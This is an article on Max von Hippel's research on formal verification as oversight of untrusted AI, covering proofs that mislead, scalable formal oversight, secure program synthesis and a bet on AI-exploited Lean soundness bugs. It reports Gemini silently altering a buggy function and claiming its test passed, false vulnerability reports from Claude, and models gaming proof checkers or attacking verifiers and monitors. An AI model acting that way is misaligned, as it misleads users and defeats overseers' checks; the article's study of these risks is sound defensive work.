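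The healthcare business is also hard to confirm. On 30 April 2026, Y Combinator still described Benchify as a code repair company. It listed the company and both founders as active, with a team of four in San Francisco. In 2024, von Hippel had expected to work on Benchify for at least five to ten years. Neither Benchify nor Y Combinator has publicly confirmed whether the company was still operating in late 2026, or whether von Hippel was still its CTO.

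## Writing on AI safety: formal checks on untrusted AI

Von Hippel's first paper on AI security appeared in 2025, while Benchify was turning to AI-generated code. In 2026 he published a series of posts on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. He argues that people should treat the output of powerful AI systems as untrusted and demand proofs about it wherever possible.

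### From parsers to AI agents

A parser is the part of a program that reads incoming data, such as an image or a web form, and works out its structure. Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, treats the acceptable inputs as a language and studies how security gets worse as that language becomes more complex. A complicated enough parser can become what LangSec researchers call a weird machine, working like a programming language in which an attacker writes the programs.

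In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (2025), von Hippel and Miyazono applied this idea to two features of AI products. With structured outputs, a language model returns data in a fixed format, such as a record with a name and an age. With tool use, it issues commands for other software to carry out, such as to search a database or send an email. Maitai, a company that routes requests to language models, found structured outputs in about 21% of its customers' requests and tool calls in about 33%. Applications usually parse the outputs and run the tools on the same server as everything else. Anyone who can influence a model's input may be able to influence its output, so applications should trust that output no more than input from a stranger.

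One remedy is a stricter check on the format. An ordinary type can require the age to be a whole number, but many applications need to check a relationship between several entries. In the slides for their talk, von Hippel and Miyazono give the example of a model that returns some code and a list of imports. The list should include every package the code uses. They suggest contracts that can express any such condition. For tools, they suggest enforcing policies like "the database tool never deletes data", or giving the model a temporary copy of the database.

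They also considered having AI systems prove their own code correct. In 2025 they called it an open question whether these systems could consistently prove nontrivial theorems about software. Claude's proofs about 123 open-source libraries have since largely answered it.

Their paper names two alternatives to formal checks: training the model to pursue its users' goals (alignment), and having humans review everything it produces. They expected AI-generated solutions to become too complex for review, and commercial pressure to discourage it anyway. Their survey of five start-up founders, which they call anecdotal, doesn't show this happening yet. Four still had people review code, and none let AI change live software on its own.

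Von Hippel says he moved into AI safety because he thinks AI capabilities are growing fast and could have catastrophic effects. He works on formal checks because they solve some of the problems and he knows of no better solution to those. Another reason he gives is his belief that security holes harm society and that programmers don't care enough about them. Any other motive is an inference. His doctoral work may have led him to AI safety, since in it he replaced one component of a protocol with a process that could do anything, which is close to how he now treats an AI model. Benchify would also have gained from a demand for proofs.

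### Proofs that mislead

By the start of 2026, AI systems could prove difficult theorems in Lean, and programmers were discussing formal verification as the obvious way to make AI reliable. Von Hippel and Quinn Dougherty, first author of *FVSpec*, thought much of this discussion was naive. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs*, they describe several ways a formally correct proof can mislead.

The proof may concern the wrong program. An early version of Google's Gemini was given a sorting function with a deliberate bug and asked for a property-based test. It corrected the function without saying so, tested the corrected version and reported that it passed. The same can happen when an AI model rewrites Python code in Lean to prove something about it. Von Hippel had met this problem in his GossipSub work, where he and his coauthors ran tests to compare their formal model with the real implementation.

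The theorem may also establish less than it seems to. Suppose someone proves that a translation from Python to Lean preserves the meaning of every program, but the proof assumes that the program eventually stops. The proof guarantees nothing about a program that might run forever. Similarly, a proof about C code doesn't cover the compiler or the chip unless the theorem's statement describes them too. Adding them makes the statement longer, and a human has to read it even if nobody reads the proof.

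Finally, the theorem prover itself may have a soundness bug, a flaw that lets it accept a false statement as proved. One such bug is enough to prove anything. If a prover accepts both "A" and "not A", then "A or B" follows from "A" for any B, and B follows because "not A" rules out A. Agda, a prover popular with type theorists, had 9 open and 74 closed reports of such contradictions when the post appeared. ACL2, which von Hippel used in his doctorate, also lets users mark code as trusted, and Dougherty and von Hippel used this feature to make it accept that 1 + 1 = 3. An honest colleague would have no reason to do that, but an AI system whose training rewards accepted proofs might. At the time, the pair couldn't think of a case in which a soundness bug had helped a model mislead someone, though they expected the danger to grow.

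A reader replied that theorem provers are still closer to withstanding attack than other systems, and that Lean's weaknesses come from a lack of effort rather than any basic difficulty. Von Hippel agreed. Another reader suggested writing software in Lean from the start to avoid having to translate it. Von Hippel doubted that ordinary programmers would leave Python and TypeScript in the foreseeable future.

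### A weekend test in January 2026

Von Hippel also wanted to know whether AI could find real vulnerabilities. He distrusted the academic research, partly because it relied on competition puzzles and partly because the answers might have been in the training data. So in January 2026 he used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for them in a few programs already installed on his computer.

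Claude found nothing useful in the programs that read images, and in one case it reported a documented feature as a flaw. In htmltree, a small program that reads web pages, it claimed two vulnerabilities and ran code to demonstrate each. The first required changing a setting, and an attacker with enough access to do that would have no reason to carry out the attack. For the second, Claude misunderstood the purpose of one of the program's options. Both demonstrations ran as Claude had described, but neither showed a vulnerability. Von Hippel concluded that making an agent test its findings doesn't prevent false reports.

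This was a small test by someone who doesn't consider himself a hacker, and he assumed that others could get better results. His account appears in *Secure Program Synthesis*, a collection of posts on LessWrong, alongside Stanislav Fort's *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*. OpenSSL is software that encrypts much of the traffic on the Internet, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers don't yet know about.

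AI systems have since gone far beyond what von Hippel saw that weekend. Schneier's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) reports that Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and has fixed them all. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a large increase in the number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed and patched.

Von Hippel has also updated his own result. In a footnote to *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* (August 2026), he reports that he applied a newer model to five formal methods tools and found confirmed soundness bugs in z3, Rocq, Kani and Verus, but none in ACL2.

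### The case for scalable formal oversight

In early 2026, von Hippel set out his general position in *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*. Mike Dodds of Galois and Evan Miyazono had coined the term scalable formal oversight (SFO) for using formal methods to check or constrain what AI systems produce, whether or not the model can be trusted.

The argument starts from the possibility that very capable models will be misaligned, pursuing goals their users don't share, and that nobody will be able to train this out of them. In his letter for SoTA Letters, von Hippel argues that alignment training cannot make a useful model refuse every harmful request, because the same ability is good in one context and bad in another. An engineer at a bank and a criminal may both ask a model to look for holes in the bank's software, and the criminal can claim to be the engineer. This is a good argument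 against relying on refusals, but a weaker one against alignment as a whole, since a model that cannot tell when a customer is lying might still be honest about the code it writes.

He also has doubts about an international pause in AI development. He argues that a pause would not stop people from using models they have already downloaded, and that fear of rivals training in secret would give states a reason to do the same. The first point concerns only existing models, so a pause could still delay more dangerous ones. The second depends on how well countries could monitor one another, which he doesn't examine in the letter.

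If a model's goals can't be trusted, someone has to check its work, and checking is much harder than generating. A model can write more code in an afternoon than a team can read in a month. Von Hippel rejects using a second model as the judge, because it might be compromised too.

A proof can be checked without trusting the AI that wrote it, because a theorem prover contains no AI and treats a proof the same way whoever wrote it. Von Hippel describes SFO as "about the box, not the monster you put in it". Once someone has stated the safety requirement formally, the result depends on the prover rather than on statistics about how the model usually behaves.

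Formal checks would be of little use if the proofs still took experts years. Von Hippel points to AI systems such as Harmonic's Aristotle, which had proved difficult theorems for him in information theory, linear algebra and group theory. If AI can supply the proofs, engineers no longer have to restrict themselves to questions that an algorithm is guaranteed to settle, as he did when he used model checking.

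It follows that people can use a program from an untrusted model with confidence, but only as regards the properties that somebody thought to state. Von Hippel makes this point himself, and lists other limits:

- The code may be dangerous in a way that nobody specified, or that nobody could specify. A text that manipulates its readers breaks no rule about how a program runs.
- The model may attack the verifier instead of finding a proof.
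- Many harms have nothing to do with code. A theorem prover can't stop a model from explaining how to make a chemical weapon.
- Checking costs money, so the companies that host models need a reason to pay for it. With open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the user has to want it too.

Besides secure programs, the agenda aims to limit what an AI agent does while it works, for example with a monitor that enforces rules about which files it may open. Here von Hippel returns to weird machines. Each of an agent's tools may be harmless on its own, but together they may let it contact other agents or run arbitrary programs. He wants a theory that would show when a set of permissions gives an agent such abilities.

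One reader asked whether this research might backfire by making misaligned agents better programmers. Von Hippel shared the concern. His loose intuition was that AI would surpass humans at software engineering within two years anyway, perhaps without becoming good at formal methods, so he might as well push for formal methods, which offer some control. He added that he might be "disastrously wrong". His argument is strongest if formal methods would lag behind without such a push. The progress of 2026 suggests that large AI companies are improving AI at both anyway, which reduces both the harm and the good his work could do.

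### Program, specification and proof

Von Hippel has developed secure program synthesis (SPS) further than any other part of the agenda. In March 2026 he, Simon Henniger, Dougherty and Miyazono defined it as producing a program S, a specification φ of what it means for S to be secure, and a proof P that S satisfies φ. They write this as P ⊢ (S ⊨ φ).

Suppose a company wants a program that stores its customers' invoices. φ might be the rule that no customer can download another customer's invoice. If the AI system omits the ownership check from one download path, φ is false and no valid proof exists, so a sound prover rejects every attempt until the system fixes the program. But if the program also displays previews of invoices, and nobody thought of them when writing φ, the proof can succeed even though every customer can read everyone else's invoices in the previews.

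The paper gives libcrux, a cryptographic library, as a real example of this problem. Its developers had formally verified it, but only for a narrow set of properties, and outsiders found serious vulnerabilities elsewhere in the code. Since what counts as secure depends on what users want, the paper treats writing specifications as mainly a problem of designing tools for people. Such a tool might show the user examples of what a program does, ask which look wrong, and infer rules from the answers.

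They also doubt that companies can solve SPS by building AI mathematicians. A mathematical theorem is usually short but may take great ingenuity to prove, whereas in software verification the individual steps are often easy but the statement involves the whole codebase. Programmers also change their specifications constantly and can't wait days for a new proof each time. The authors mention a counterexample, a proof about sphere packing by the company Math Inc that ran to hundreds of thousands of lines, so mathematical AI may also have to learn to handle size.

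Another question is who would pay for specifications. The manager of a four-person start-up has little interest in preventing a security failure that might happen in a year. The authors therefore want specifications to make programming faster, for instance by giving each AI agent a precise plan and serving as documentation that can't go out of date unnoticed.

A reader of the SFO post argued that better specification tools would only move the difficulty, because a machine can check that a program satisfies its specification, but no proof can show that the specification fits the world. Von Hippel agreed and offered to put the reader in touch with well-funded people who work on these problems. Formalization still helps, because a one-page specification is easier to examine than a million lines of code, but people have to judge whether that specification is right.

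In August, the computer scientist Adam Chlipala was more optimistic. He expected AI to redesign whole systems instead of patching old components. Engineers at a nuclear power station would then need only a simple specification about producing electricity safely, and wouldn't have to reconstruct what a decades-old control program was meant to do. Another commenter, whom von Hippel addresses as Jason, argued that specification is easy if you pick the right boundary. His example was a sandbox whose programs can't write to files outside it.

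Von Hippel replied that such a rule would exclude all web access, since a web request can always have effects elsewhere. AI companies want their models to browse, so they would never use this sandbox. He maintains that nearly every system that looks easy to specify becomes harder to specify once it has to meet commercial needs. Jason's rule is simple, but a rule that allowed only some web requests would have to define which effects are acceptable, which is difficult.

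### Datasets, community and funding

Von Hippel considers benchmarks essential because AI companies train towards them. RealPBT, the dataset he published with Boehs and Ginesin, contains about 54,000 property-based tests from public code. BuddenBench, which he made alone, collects more than 1,000 open problems in pure mathematics, many with statements in Lean.

He also tries to bring people into the field. He bought the domain fmxai.org for a site on formal methods and AI that would list jobs, and has helped with a conference on the subject. By early 2026, he had been running the Boston Computation Club, a discussion group, for about six years. He and Dougherty started a group chat on secure program synthesis, and he co-created a fellowship on the same topic with Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. The newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2026) described the number of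 blog posts about the topic as growing exponentially that spring.

In the July 2026 post *Your software should build itself*, he argues that the distinction between a program and the agent that writes it is outdated, and that future software will contain the agent that builds it.

In his August funding post, von Hippel advises charities hoping to prevent a wave of AI-enabled cybercrime not to pay a few San Francisco companies to rewrite popular software in Lean. Much of what that software is supposed to do is recorded only in old emails and bug reports, or was never written down, so an AI agent would miss it. He would rather train experts around the world and send them to hospitals, banks and utilities to secure their systems. Chlipala replied that American university research groups probably already train more such people than all AI safety fellowships combined. Von Hippel strongly agreed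 about the value of established institutions.

The advice also departs from his doctoral work. He now recommends against funding better model checkers for existing languages, and wants tools that prove things about the running system rather than a model of it. His position on reusable specifications is less settled. In March he and his coauthors wrote that the promise of a library of safety properties for many different programs is generally misleading, because each property refers to what a particular program does. In August he recommended funding such libraries. The two positions are consistent if the library consists of finished components, each with its own specification and proof.

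### The bet on Lean

The August post also calls for rewards for people who find soundness bugs. Lean had just had a prominent one. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The "disproof" exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs. According to the developers' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they pushed a fix one hour after the bug was reported to them.

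Von Hippel then announced a bet about whether AI could do this without anyone noticing for a while. His opponent, Thomas, is probably the Thomas Murrills whom he thanks in the SFO post, and works on Lean at the Mathlib Initiative. They bet $256, which the loser will pay to a charity of the winner's choice. Von Hippel wins if all of the following happens within a year of the announcement:

- Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that comes up for discussion on Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum, for example because it claims to settle an important question.
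- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend some time examining the proof and discussing it there.
- It passes Comparator, a tool that checks a submitted proof against a trusted statement of the theorem.
- The proof is flawed, either because it subtly misstates the problem or because it exploits a subtle bug or vulnerability in Lean.
- It takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover the flaw.

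Von Hippel's main reason is how companies train their models. Lean can mark a proof as right or wrong automatically, so it is an attractive source of rewards, and models trained on rewards often learn to cheat. He worries that a model that learns to get past both Lean and the company's monitors would also be good at deceiving people. His experience in security has taught him that no system is certain to be safe. He can easily imagine an innocent-looking tactic (a command that builds part of a proof) corrupting the computer's memory in a way that breaks soundness. He also points out that people often struggle to see what code does by reading it.

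Thomas also expects more soundness bugs and expects AI systems to exploit them, but he thinks the Lean community would notice. Lean lets programmers inspect a proof at every stage of its processing, and a trick that works at one stage tends to show up at another. For example, when somebody wrote out the faulty definition from the Collatz "disproof" as ordinary source code, Lean rejected it. Programmers can also export a suspicious proof as plain data and examine it without running any of the attacker's code.

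These defences work best against bugs in Lean, and less well against a valid proof in which a definition doesn't mean what mathematicians take it to mean. Thomas admits that he has considered this route only lightly. However, von Hippel needs a proof that attracts expert attention and survives it for two days, which is difficult. He accepts that the Collatz "disproof" would not have counted, because any reviewer, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat.

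Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another flaw, which the security company found in September with the help of GPT-5.6. Lean's logic and its compiled code gave different answers for the same operation on a piece of text, and this contradiction made it possible to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The flaw was not in the kernel. Trail of Bits presented the proof as a bug from the start, so it would not win the bet either.

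In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day. The proof therefore doesn't meet the condition that it be flawed, and von Hippel has until at least August 2027 for a proof that does to appear.
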